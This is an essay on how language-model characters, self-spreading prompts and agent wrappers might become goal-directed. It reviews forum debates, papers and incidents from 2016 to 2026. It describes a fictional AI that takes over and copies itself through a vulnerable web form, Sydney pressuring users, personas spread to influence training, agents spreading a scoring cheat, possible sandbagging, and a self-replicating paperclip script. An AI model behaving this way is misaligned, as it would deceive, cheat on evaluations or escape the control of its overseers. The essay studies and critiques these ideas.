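In the worst case, many versions of one character would work together to gain influence, in pursuit of goals that nobody chose. The post expressed more concern about prompts of this kind than about language models themselves.

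Small differences in how well prompts spread would compound. Suppose each conversation started by one version of a prompt leads to 1.2 new conversations on average, while another version leads to 1.1. After twenty rounds, the first has grown about 38-fold and the second less than sevenfold. A version that averages less than one new conversation per conversation dies out.

This kind of selection doesn't require an agent. A commenter called chain letters the closest comparison, and they can circulate for decades even though they have no goals. To count as an agent, the character would have to change its approach when a reader resisted, and spreading successfully would not prove that it had done so.

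The effect on later training is also hard to judge. A million posts of 300 tokens each would be only 0.1% of the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 trained on, too little to matter for most predictions. But the posts might matter a lot when the prompt shows an AI talking about itself, because less of the other training text would be relevant.

The author doubted that GPT-3 could support such characters, mainly because 2,048 tokens leave little room to specify a complicated one. The author expected early versions to be at most slightly more intelligent than people, since ordinary people wrote the training text, although the selection of text for later datasets could change that. Strong models would also be expensive to run at first, but the author guessed that a model comparable to GPT-3 might fit on a phone within five years. Microsoft released one, Phi-3-mini, in April 2024, less than four years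 later.

Another commenter thought prompts were too weak to keep a text system working toward a lasting goal. The commenter argued that a prompt's influence fades after a short stretch of text, and that prompts produce only likely continuations, while achieving a goal may require unlikely ones. The commenter expected people to program goals into these systems more directly.

In the summer of 2020, *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) suggested that ideas might spread among AI systems. Daniel Filan replied that a theory of memes needs a population in which they copy themselves, mutate and compete. In 2020, the population in which prompts could spread was mostly people, so the spread of prompts depended on what people chose to share.

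### Text about dangerous AI

In July 2020, LessWrong users discussed what could go wrong if someone asked GPT-N to write a post for the Alignment Forum. One participant worried about posts that would require GPT-N to work out what a hostile AI would do. A warning about superhumanly persuasive arguments might include one as an example. A detailed account of an AI takeover might give terrorists a plan that would work without AI. GPT-N might also start simulating an inner optimizer halfway through writing a post about them.

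The first two dangers require only a capable author. The third assumes that predicting an agent accurately enough amounts to running one. This resembles Branwen's claim that pretending to plan well enough is planning. Another participant suggested asking GPT-N for a counterargument to any alarming post, which would help if the post were persuasive but mistaken, but not if it contained a usable plan. Someone also posted an apparently machine-written attempt at the task, which introduced a series on auditing AI systems and ended after defining artificial intelligence.

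Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) turned the third danger into a detailed scenario. A research system named HQU learns from rewards in games and on websites, and also learns to predict text. One of its training texts describes "Clippy", an AI that behaves well at first and later turns on people to make paperclips. To predict Clippy's words, HQU has to model Clippy's situation, which closely resembles its own, and it assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. It also estimates that a takeover would bring far more reward than it has ever received, so even this probability starts to affect its choices. It then treats each Clippy-like choice as further evidence that it is Clippy. Eventually it breaks into a remote computer through a badly written web form and copies itself there.

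The probability of Clippy could rise quickly. If each such choice is ten times as likely from Clippy as from a safe system, two choices raise the probability from 0.001% to 0.1%, and three more raise it to about 50%.

If HQU's identity was fixed from the beginning, it makes the error that Ortega and colleagues described when it treats its own choices as evidence of whether it is Clippy. In sampled text, though, a sinister line does help determine who is speaking, so this part of the story applies well to text predictors.

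In the LessWrong discussion of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, one reader proposed filling the internet with stories about friendly AI, so that a system like HQU, the story's AI, might recognize itself in those instead of in Clippy. Another replied that recognition alone would change nothing, because HQU follows Clippy's example only after predicting that doing so would increase its reward. GPT-3 had no reward to predict, so it would have treated Clippy as just another character.

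Other readers doubted the mechanism even for HQU. One asked why training would produce a system that maximizes expected reward, when training only reinforces whatever earned reward before. Another pointed out that HQU could have read about aligned AI and concluded that it was aligned. A defender said the story was meant to answer common objections to AI risk, and this failure didn't have to be likely. A reader who found the mechanism very implausible was still nervous that web crawlers could collect the story. Another commenter posted a mock argument, apparently aimed at future training data, that AI was much more likely to turn out like CelestAI, a character from *My Little Pony* fan fiction.

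An obvious objection is that writing about a takeover is different from carrying one out, but its force depends on what software does with the text. A model whose output appears only in a text window can describe an attack without carrying it out, just as Agatha Christie wrote about murders without committing any. In Branwen's story, however, HQU's output goes to live websites, where sending the text of an attack carries it out. The objection is also weaker against persuasion, which needs only a reader, so the 2020 post fits a plain text predictor better than Branwen's story does.

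### Characters that people met before ChatGPT

In 2020 many people first tried GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a game in which players type an action and the model writes what happens next. Its characters could argue, bargain and remember recent events, but the model could also write the player's part. When one player asked a character named Bob how many letters are in "apple", Bob answered six, and the game's text then had the player's character nod and hand over $1,000. Bob had convinced the player's character but not the player, and a character that was really trying to influence people would have to tell the two apart.

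Another AI Dungeon session led to a dispute over whether GPT-3 was hiding an ability. A character named John failed to learn to tell balanced parentheses from unbalanced ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that GPT-3 might have understood the task but predicted that John wouldn't. If so, this was possibly the first case of an AI pretending to be stupider than it was. He offered $1,000 for OpenAI to determine whether that had happened.

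The evidence suggested that the model simply could not balance parentheses. By one count, John answered 18 of 32 questions correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well about 30% of the time. The user who ran the session had also edited out wrong feedback from John's teacher, a character who should have known the answers. A commenter then had the model simulate mathematicians, calculators and a programming environment, but none of them balanced parentheses reliably.

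Several commenters thought it was obvious that a model trained to imitate people would write ignorant characters. It was less clear whether the model worked out the right answer and then replaced it with a mistake that suited the character, or never worked it out at all. Output alone could not show which, and one commenter was 99% sure that no existing tool for examining networks could either.

Some GPT-3 characters wrote as if they knew they were fictional. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* reports janus's explanation that this usually began with a mistake. If a woman in a Victorian story takes out a cell phone, the model has to continue a text in which Victorians have cell phones. A dream or a simulation would explain that, so the characters start to discuss whether they are in one. GPT-3 also sometimes repeated a sentence over and over and then added that a language model had written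 the text. Its training data included discussions of GPT-2, which also repeated itself.

The most striking examples were heavily selected. Janus used a tool called Loom to choose among many continuations at each point, then picked a favorite story, and Astral Codex Ten quoted the best parts of it. Such passages show that ordinary prediction can give a character true information about its situation, but they are not evidence that the model kept track of that situation in other conversations.

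The LaMDA affair showed how much a simulated character could affect a user. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told *The Washington Post* that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google disagreed, suspended him and fired him in July. Lemoine told *Wired* that LaMDA had asked him for a lawyer and that he had invited one to his home.

So a character's words had led an expert to act on its behalf, to his own great detriment, which is most of what step 3 requires. It is much less clear that LaMDA produced those words because of their likely effect. Lemoine had introduced the subject by asking whether it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and "yes" was a natural continuation. Google had also fine-tuned LaMDA for conversation, so it was not a pure text predictor. Commentators had no standard way to say whether they meant LaMDA's network or the character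 until September, when janus's *Simulators* gave them separate names.

### Asking for text from the future

In January 2023, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues made the 2020 worry about GPT-N more precise in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They treated a language model as a predictor of what people would find if they collected text from the world. They hoped to get useful safety research from a powerful model by giving it the right prompt, such as the heading of an Alignment Forum post from 2050. But by 2050 a misaligned AI might be writing the posts. The predictor would then produce what that AI would write, even though the predictor had no goals of its own.

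Asking for better work increases the risk. Suppose a model expects AI systems to write 20% of the research posts in some future year. It expects half of these to solve a certain problem, compared with only 5% of the posts by people. If the prompt implies that a post solves the problem, the probability that an AI wrote it rises to

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.71.

Asking for a post from the present would still be dangerous, because a full solution to AI alignment would be so surprising today that the model might infer a strange cause, such as a hostile AI that had deceived everyone. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommended prompts that ask the model to predict people doing difficult work in a world without advanced AI. They considered it highly unsafe to ask a powerful predictor to predict itself or another AI, which is what a chatbot's prompt does when it ends with "AI:".

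The models of the time showed little sign of predicting the future. GPT-3.5 tended to write as someone in the present even when told otherwise. A related model often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as fake, but it was inconsistent. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues weakly favored the view that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. Both models had been fine-tuned, so these results are only indirect evidence about base models.

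### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that ran on an early version of GPT-4. Its character, internally named Sydney, soon became notorious. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. After searching the web for Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, it called him a threat. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns.

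Sydney fits the forecast of a character that pressures its readers, but it didn't do so skillfully, since Roose simply published the transcript. The exchange with von Hagen also showed a faster feedback route than the one the 2020 post described. Once a search put text about Sydney in the prompt, that text could change what Sydney wrote, with no new training.

### The chatbot personas of 2025

A closer match to the 2020 forecast appeared in 2025. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) draws on hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a chatbot, most often ChatGPT 4o. The personas shared the themes of spirals, recursion and their own awareness. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a post from one user's account in which a persona named Nexis said that it, not the user, had written the post.

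Users shared short prompts called "seeds" to bring out similar personas, and longer files called "spores" to preserve a particular persona or move it to another model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. Many of the personas' manifestos were explicitly meant to enter the training data of later models. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April. The phenomenon subsided in August, when OpenAI withdrew 4o, although a user campaign led OpenAI to restore the model within days.

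These reports confirm that prompts can produce recognizable characters and that people will spread such prompts, sometimes to influence future training. They do not show that any later model assigned the personas a higher probability as a result. Because Lopez looked for people who posted about their personas, the sample can't show how common the personas were or how many users kept them private.

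It is also unclear how much the spread of prompts shaped the personas. Users were upset to find that others had the same supposedly unique insights, so Lopez thought that the main themes had arisen independently in most cases. That suggests that many copies of 4o shared a tendency that would produce similar personas even if nobody passed on a seed. OpenAI had trained 4o well beyond text prediction, so the tendency may not come from imitating people.

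Lopez considered several readings, including friendly personas with human-like wishes and a deliberate first attempt at a takeover. She thought it most likely that the personas harmed some users and spread because of how they behaved, mostly without malice or a plan. A critic replied that this left out the users' reasons. People who believe that a persona is sentient and in trouble may post its messages out of kindness, and the critic argued that calling these people hosts explains as little as calling Christianity a text that infects its readers. Lopez answered that a parasite can make its host happy to help. But the critic is right that any prediction about which prompts will spread has to explain why people share them. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, examined what the comparison with parasites predicts.

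Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the selection step directly in *Mind Viruses*. They set six AI agents to work on a shared coding project and instructed one of them to spread a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. Another model repeatedly rewrote these instructions, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief by the end.

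Harmless beliefs spread more easily than harmful ones. Belief in AI supremacy took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Few beliefs spread well when they had to pass through one agent to reach the rest, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to them. The most successful instructions often developed the same themes of consciousness, persistence and resonance, whatever belief they promoted. This resembles what Lopez saw on Reddit and supports the idea that these themes come partly from the models.

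The experiment shows that selection can find prompts that spread, as the 2020 post expected, but here the researchers did the selecting and told the first agent to spread its belief. Behavior can also spread without such selection or instruction. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to cheat the scoring system, and the trick reached others through a shared library and later through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others reported it. The trick spread because it raised scores, not because a character was trying to copy itself.

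Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* considers a case closer to the original argument, in which an AI's instances share a long-term memory. If one instance comes to value long-term influence, it has a reason to write notes that pass this value on to later instances. The value could then spread without human readers or retraining, both of which the 2020 argument depended on.

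## The view that people would build agents out of text predictors

Several writers thought that text predictors would become agents because people would build software around them. Users want things done and companies compete to do them, so these writers expected somebody to write an ordinary program that supplied the goals, memory and means of acting that a model lacked. On this view, it hardly matters whether the model has goals of its own.

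### Why tools might give way to agents

The argument is older than GPT-3. Gwern Branwen made it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a reply to Karnofsky's proposal to build powerful AI as a tool. Branwen accepted that people could build such tools but expected agents to beat them, first in the market and then in intelligence.

The economic argument starts from the person who has to act on a tool's output. If a fraction h of the time per decision goes to that person, and the machine's share of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

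1 / (h + (1 − h) / s).

Branwen's example is high-frequency trading in which a human supervisor accounts for half of the delay. Making the program ten times as fast makes trading only 1.8 times as fast, and no program can more than double the speed. A competitor without a supervisor has no such limit. The incentive to remove the supervisor therefore grows as the program improves, and a firm might even switch to an AI that is worse in other respects.

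The person may also stop being much of a safeguard. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

People usually want a result more than advice about how to get it, just as a driver who asks for directions wants to arrive. Branwen acknowledged that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to adopt them to persist. Eric Drexler, however, argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win out economically.

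Branwen's technical argument begins with a short proof that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. Branwen noted that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses.

A better reason to build agents is that a learner that chooses its own data can learn much faster. Suppose it has to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. It needs roughly a thousand tests if it picks temperatures at random, but only ten if each test halves the remaining range.

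Branwen's closest parallel to a language model is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, before it played against itself. AlphaGo first learned to predict the next move in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after self-play, when it could try positions that no human record contained. Records of skilled people also leave out the blunders they avoid, so a pure predictor learns little about how to recover from them.

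Branwen had warned in the essay that a clever enough tool would need internal planners, which might discover dangerous plans and carry them out. In an aside added later, Branwen wrote that this had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only on prediction, imitated agents so well.

### Forecasts after GPT-3

In the July 2020 collection by Zimmermann and colleagues, Chalmers compared GPT-3 to an engine that could drive many agents and suggested how this might happen. He wrote that language models probably had limits in perception and action, but that it "may be possible" to couple them to mechanisms that overcome those limits. He still thought human-level AI was probably decades away.

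LessWrong commenters discussed how big this step was in the same month. One thought that a text predictor might not be an agent by itself, but that people could retrain it as one "fairly easily" or build it into a larger system that used tree search. Another expected a simple tree search running on "GPT-6" to understand language as people do and still be "incredibly dumb" as an agent. They disagreed about whether acting well is harder than understanding language, and neither gave a probability.

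Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, described such a system in August. Leo Gao accepted that GPT-3 had no memory of past interactions and could not follow goals. But a good predictor of text has to know a lot about what tends to happen in the world, and a program could extract that knowledge by asking for it. His design works roughly as follows:

1. The user sets a goal, such as getting as many paperclips as possible.
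2. The program describes the current situation and has the model list things it could do.
3. For each option, the model predicts what would follow. The program might describe spending $100 on the cheapest paperclips on eBay and ask how many paperclips that would bring.
4. The program tries out many sequences of actions in this way, averages the results for each first step, and picks the best. This is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs also use.
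5. The model breaks the chosen action into smaller tasks and translates them into computer code, shell commands or key presses, which the program runs.
6. The model summarizes what happened, and the summary becomes part of the next description. From time to time, it also deletes details that no longer matter.

Suppose buying from a shop would bring 10,000 paperclips, while bidding at an auction would bring 20,000 if the bid wins and 4,000 if it loses. If the bid wins in half of the model's predictions, the auction averages 12,000, so the program bids. But if the real chance of winning is only one in four, the auction averages 8,000 and the program has chosen the worse option. A search like this tends to pick actions that the model overrates, so it needs an accurate model of the world.

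Gao called the design in *Building AGI Using Language Models* a thought experiment. He said that GPT-3 was not good enough at predicting the world, and that his most doubtful assumption was that larger models would be better. Still, he thought the path had "a non-negligible chance of working". A commenter on the LessWrong version suggested another route, training agents by reinforcement learning with people's spoken or written feedback as the reward.

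Gao's search runs in ordinary software that anyone can read, whereas Maxwell worried about a search hidden in the network. It also restores the separate scoring step that Karnofsky wanted tools to have, and a cautious programmer could show the highest-scoring action to a person instead of running it. But the scores come from the network, and nobody could explain how it produced them.

Many later wrappers left out the tree search and simply asked the model for its next action. Such a program needs only a few lines:

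```
memory = ""
repeat until finished:
    action = model(goal + memory + "Next action:")
    result = run(action)
    memory = memory + action + result
```

The network's weights stay the same, and the program carries only text from one step to the next. Every prompt includes the goal, so the goal lasts as long as the program runs. If an action fails, the program includes the failure in the next prompt, and a model that predicts what a competent person would do after that failure will suggest something else. The whole system therefore changes its actions when their effects change, as an agent does, even if the network is just continuing a document.

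The most detailed forecast was Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, published in August 2021. It describes the next five years in order, each following from the last. In 2022, people dream of assistants that will carry out instructions like "Buy me a USB stick" by searching the web, comparing prices and placing the order. Programmers build them as "bureaucracies", in which many calls to a model divide up a task, but these aren't very useful yet. In 2024, models write notes to themselves between steps, then go off track and produce gibberish. In 2025, developers train whole bureaucracies by reinforcement learning, at first to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Assistants become useful for serious work in 2026.

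Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for these events. He called the story the most plausible detailed one he could write, but fully expected reality to diverge from it quickly.

### Veedrac's paperclip script

Gao and Kokotajlo imagined people who set out to build agents, but in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer Veedrac described a developer who tries hard to avoid building one. The developer has built a GPT with better intuition than any human and has good reasons to think it harmless. It has no desires, because training never rewarded it for gathering resources. Its computation is limited to one pass through the network, equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought. It has no information about the date or the machine it is running on, and its abilities are a collection of specialized tricks that doesn't include a general reasoner.

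The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends two online shops. When the developer asks for a better way, it answers with a short program that does three things:

1. It calls the model and has it list ideas for getting paperclips.
2. It calls the model again for each idea, to get code that would carry it out.
3. It runs all of that code.

The model writes the program because a program looks like a good answer to the prompt, which doesn't require a hidden motive. The prompt describes the speaker as a smart and helpful language model, and such a speaker would know that language models can write simple programs. The model has no information about how to call itself, so it makes up a plausible command.

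In the story, the developer doesn't run the program, but Veedrac describes what might happen if someone did. It could crash, or place a dozen orders on Amazon. Or the output of one call might point out that the calls are badly coordinated and suggest telling later ones how much time is left. To do that, it has to include a new version of the program that made the call. The new version can change itself further, and its successors spread to other machines using commands they find in the developer's history. One branch starts to keep its results in a database, becomes much better organized than the rest and shuts them down. By then the system as a whole is pursuing paperclips with great skill, although the network inside it hasn't changed and still has no goals.

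Veedrac concluded that the danger comes from being extremely good at finding answers to broad questions. Agents matter because they are effective, so a good enough search for effective plans will tend to find them. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help much, since it can recommend calling a different model. An older post, *Tools want to become agents*, contains an early form of this argument. A tool that has to find the best plan that uses its owner's resources is itself one of those resources.

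Veedrac calls the first program an agent because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. By the definition used here, it becomes an agent only when a later call adds the part of the loop that feeds results back into the next choice. Until then, it runs every idea once and never counts the paperclips.

The least certain part of the story is how the program grows, because the model has to keep writing code that works on a machine it has little information about. Veedrac replies that only one branch has to succeed. Suppose that growth takes 50 successive steps and each works 90% of the time. A single branch then succeeds about once in 200 attempts, but the chance that at least one of a thousand independent branches succeeds is over 99%. However, the same model writes all of the branches, so a mistake that stops one may well stop them all.

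The model in the story is also more than a text predictor, because its makers have tuned it to be informative and honest with the help of human raters. A base model would continue the conversation with what a person would probably have written, and few people would answer a question about office supplies by writing a program that calls itself. The argument therefore fits the tuned models that came after GPT-3 better than base models.

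One commenter objected that most highly optimized answers are harmless. If someone wants the length of a piece of wood to the nearest atom, the answer is a number on paper, though the equipment needed to get it might be dangerous. Veedrac replied that the number is safe because it leaves so little room for choice. A request for a program that makes the measurement, or for the best way to run a factory, leaves far more.

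Another commenter called the post more of a story than an argument, and disagreed with separating planning ability from agency, because people have to keep thinking while they carry out a plan. Veedrac replied that the model in the story chooses its actions one at a time, and that thinking of a good next action is different from being the agent that takes it. Both points fit the loop above, where the model does the thinking at every step and the wrapper takes the actions. But the objection suggests that a model that had never practiced correcting its own mistakes could be excellent at single answers and poor at long tasks.

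The developer in the story avoids disaster by not running the code. A third commenter pointed out that programmers were already advertising tools that let GPT-3 operate a computer's command line, and expected somebody to run code like this at the press of a button. Veedrac agreed that GPT-3 was no such threat, but wanted readers to conclude more than that they should avoid running a network's code, since advice can also change the world, more slowly.

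### Where the intelligence would be

Some skeptics agreed that people would build agents but doubted that agency would matter as much as Branwen thought. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that AI systems with long-term goals would have no great advantage over people who pursued their own long-term goals with the help of more limited AI. These limited systems could drive cars, write code and trade stocks as well as answer questions.

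Barak returned to the subject in 2023, arguing that if a model's intelligence depends on how much computation goes into training it, most of that intelligence has to come from a kind of training that can use enormous amounts of data. Training a predictor can do this because the text already exists, while an agent has to act and wait for a reward. Barak mentioned 3.6 trillion training steps, which would take more than 110,000 years if each one required a one-second wait. Barak therefore pictured a stock-trading agent as an "intelligence forklift", a predictor that accounts for 99.9% of the computation, with thin layers of tuning and prompting on top.

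Another forum user replied that people on LessWrong already largely accepted this picture, but suspected that less followed from it than Barak thought. The exchange ended with Barak still suspecting that the picture had further implications.

Barak's argument explains well why developers start with prediction, but it is weaker as a limit on agents, because rewards don't always take long to arrive. AlphaGo could play itself as fast as the hardware allowed, and a computer can check a math answer or test code almost immediately. The share of computation is also a poor measure of control. A forklift driver supplies almost none of the machine's power but decides where the load goes, and tuning that uses 0.1% of the computation could likewise determine what the rest is used for.

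Eliezer Yudkowsky had a different doubt, that the predictor might never be good enough. In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, he accepted GPT-3 as some evidence that scaling would work. But he wasn't convinced that developers could reach human-level performance by simply extending the same design to 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times GPT-3's number, and training it on 10 trillion samples. If he was right, systems built in some other way would become important first, and wrappers around GPT-N would matter little.

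### How the forecasts turned out

The forecast that people would try to build agents came true almost at once. By one later account, someone connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release and tried to make it run by itself. The first systems that worked reasonably well appeared in 2021 and 2022. WebGPT linked a language model to a web browser, SayCan linked one to a robot, and ReAct linked one to search tools.

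AutoGPT, released in March 2023, was close to what Gao had described, but without the tree search. A user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted GPT-4, stored notes and ran commands. It became very popular among programmers, but it often went in circles or lost track of its task. In this respect it resembled the distracted note-takers that Kokotajlo had predicted for 2024, and the "incredibly dumb" agent that the LessWrong commenter expected from a much later GPT.

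By late 2026, ordinary consumers had the assistants Kokotajlo described. OpenAI released its Dots agents to subscribers on its more expensive plans in September and to those paying $20 a month on December 2, as *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

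Kokotajlo reviewed his own forecast in an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He was pleased with the timing of the assistants, and he equated his bureaucracies with what developers now call agent frameworks. Developers did combine language models with reinforcement learning, as he had predicted, but they used custom-made problems in math, coding and web research instead of the games he had expected. A strong Diplomacy program, Cicero, appeared in 2022 but did not lead to the assistants. He had also expected far more AI propaganda than he could find evidence of.

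Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had already said of Kokotajlo that "he got it all right", before listing several exceptions. A collaborator wrote that, and the interview relied heavily on Kokotajlo's own judgment, so both assessments may be generous. Even so, the forecast was made more than a year before ChatGPT and was right about the product and the year.

Karnofsky's expectation was less accurate. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* quotes his view that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work. Chatbots that only answer questions came first and remain very common, but their makers added agency as soon as it was useful. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that they did so because users want it, the same reason Branwen gave in 2016.

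The evidence is much less clear on whether a text predictor in a wrapper is enough. Even the GPT-4 inside AutoGPT had been fine-tuned on human preferences, and developers trained later models by reinforcement learning to finish long tasks. Their success supports Branwen's claim that learning to act makes a system more capable, and the LessWrong commenter's claim that people could retrain a predictor as an agent. It is weaker evidence for Gao's design, which left the predictor unchanged. A fairer test would put a large base model, trained only to predict text, in a modern wrapper and give it the same tasks as the tuned version.

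## Is learning from examples in the prompt a kind of optimization?

A model in a wrapper can get better at a task without retraining only if it can learn from its prompt. GPT-3 could do this to some extent, though nobody had programmed it to. This ability, known as in-context learning, was therefore an obvious place to look for the kind of inner optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues had described.

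### What examples did for GPT-3

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same tasks in three ways. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt only described the task. The one-shot prompt added a single worked example, and the few-shot prompt added more, usually 10 to 100. They ran the same tests on seven smaller models trained in the same way. These are some of the results for adding two-digit numbers and for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, as percentages of correct answers:

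| Parameters | Addition, no examples | Addition, 1 | Addition, 50 | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, 1 | TriviaQA, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 19.7 | 26.5 | 32.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 38.7 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 | 41.8 | 51.3 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |

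Examples helped models of every size, and on most tasks they helped larger models more. TriviaQA is a partial exception, since 64 examples raised accuracy by 15.7 percentage points for the second-largest model and only 6.9 for GPT-3.

The two tasks also test different things. A model can't learn who won a particular battle from sixty-four questions about other subjects, so on TriviaQA the examples must mostly have helped it put facts from its training into the expected form. Addition has a rule that a model could learn from examples, but the 13-billion-parameter model did much better with one example than with fifty, which is odd if it was inferring the rule from them.

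GPT-3 had not simply memorized the sums. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 three-digit addition problems from their test and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. This doesn't show that it learned to add from the prompt, since it could already add fairly well with no examples.

Scrambled words are better evidence of new learning. In one task, Brown and colleagues put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and GPT-3 had to recover the word. It succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. They thought GPT-3 did seem to learn such tasks from the prompt, because the tasks are too artificial to appear often in training text. They also noted that unscrambling an anagram takes some search, since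 no fixed rule leads from the scrambled letters to the answer. GPT-3 solved 40% of the easier anagrams, which kept the first two and last two letters in place, and 15% of the harder ones. But these results don't show that GPT-3 searched, because a network might solve anagrams by recognizing familiar groups of letters, without trying out rearrangements.

### Learning a task or recognizing one

Brown and colleagues described training as an outer loop that adjusts the weights over billions of tokens, and the trained network's adaptation to a prompt while processing it as an inner loop. They called this arrangement "meta-learning" but deliberately left open whether the inner loop learns new tasks from scratch or recognizes tasks seen in training.

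Gwern Branwen was less cautious in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, writing that GPT-3 had "learned to learn" and that its attention mechanism served as a set of "fast weights". These are temporary values that the network computes from the prompt and keeps only while processing it, unlike the ordinary weights, which store what the network learned in training.

Branwen's explanation was that networks learn whatever is easiest. Memorizing some sums is easier than learning to add, and a small network with little data will stop there. But internet text contains too many sums to memorize, so a network that learns the general method eventually predicts better for its size. The same reasoning applies to tasks. The text contains so many slightly different tasks that learning a general method for picking them up becomes easier than learning each one separately. On this account, GPT-2 was too small, or had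 too little training, to learn that method.

This resembles John Maxwell's argument about a general procedure for looking ahead, but the procedure here would be for learning, and in 2020 nobody could say what it was.

### Working out which task is meant

In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that the model uses the examples only to infer which task it is facing and learns nothing new from them. Their paper, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, starts from the fact that a document usually sticks to one subject and style. To predict the end of a document, a model has to infer these hidden properties from the beginning. The examples in a prompt also share a hidden property, the task, and the model can infer it with the same skill.

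The calculation is the same as the sum over possible authors, but with tasks in place of authors. Suppose the task in a prompt could be either giving the opposite of a word or translating it into French, and each example is four times as likely under the first task as under the second. If the tasks start out equally likely, one example raises the probability of the first to 80%, and three raise it to more than 98%. The model must already be able to do both tasks.

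Prompts string together unrelated examples, which ordinary text rarely does. Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of language, a predictor can still identify the task from enough examples if the tasks are sufficiently distinguishable. They also trained small networks on artificial text in which each document had a hidden topic. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. The ability disappeared when the researchers removed the variety of topics from the training text. An older recurrent design also learned from examples, so the ability did not depend on attention.

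In 2022 *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, by Sewon Min and colleagues, reported an experiment that seemed to support this view. The researchers gave language models, including GPT-3, examples such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", but chose the labels at random. A system that relied on the examples to learn which reviews were positive should have done no better than guessing. But the models' accuracy was usually no more than about five percentage points lower than with correct labels. Accuracy depended much more on whether the prompt showed the right kind of text, the possible labels and the format.

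If the model only has to identify the task, we would expect wrong labels in the examples to do little harm. A list of reviews labeled "positive" and "negative" is still recognizable as a sentiment task when half of the labels are wrong, and the model can then use what it learned about sentiment in training.

But random labels are a weak test of learning, because they contain no consistent rule. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, marking every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive". Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. The largest ones often followed the reversed rule, and could also learn to use labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". A defender of the inference view can reply that "sentiment with the labels swapped" is one more task the model recognizes. That reply becomes less informative as the list of tasks grows,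 because a model that can recognize any rule from its examples is hard to distinguish from one that learns rules.

### Induction heads

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach and looked inside the network. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Their paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that one kind of head might account for most in-context learning.

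An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. The mechanism uses two layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before.
2. When the text reaches the second "Mrs", the induction head looks for a position that records "Mrs" as the preceding token. It finds "Dursley" and raises the probability of that token.

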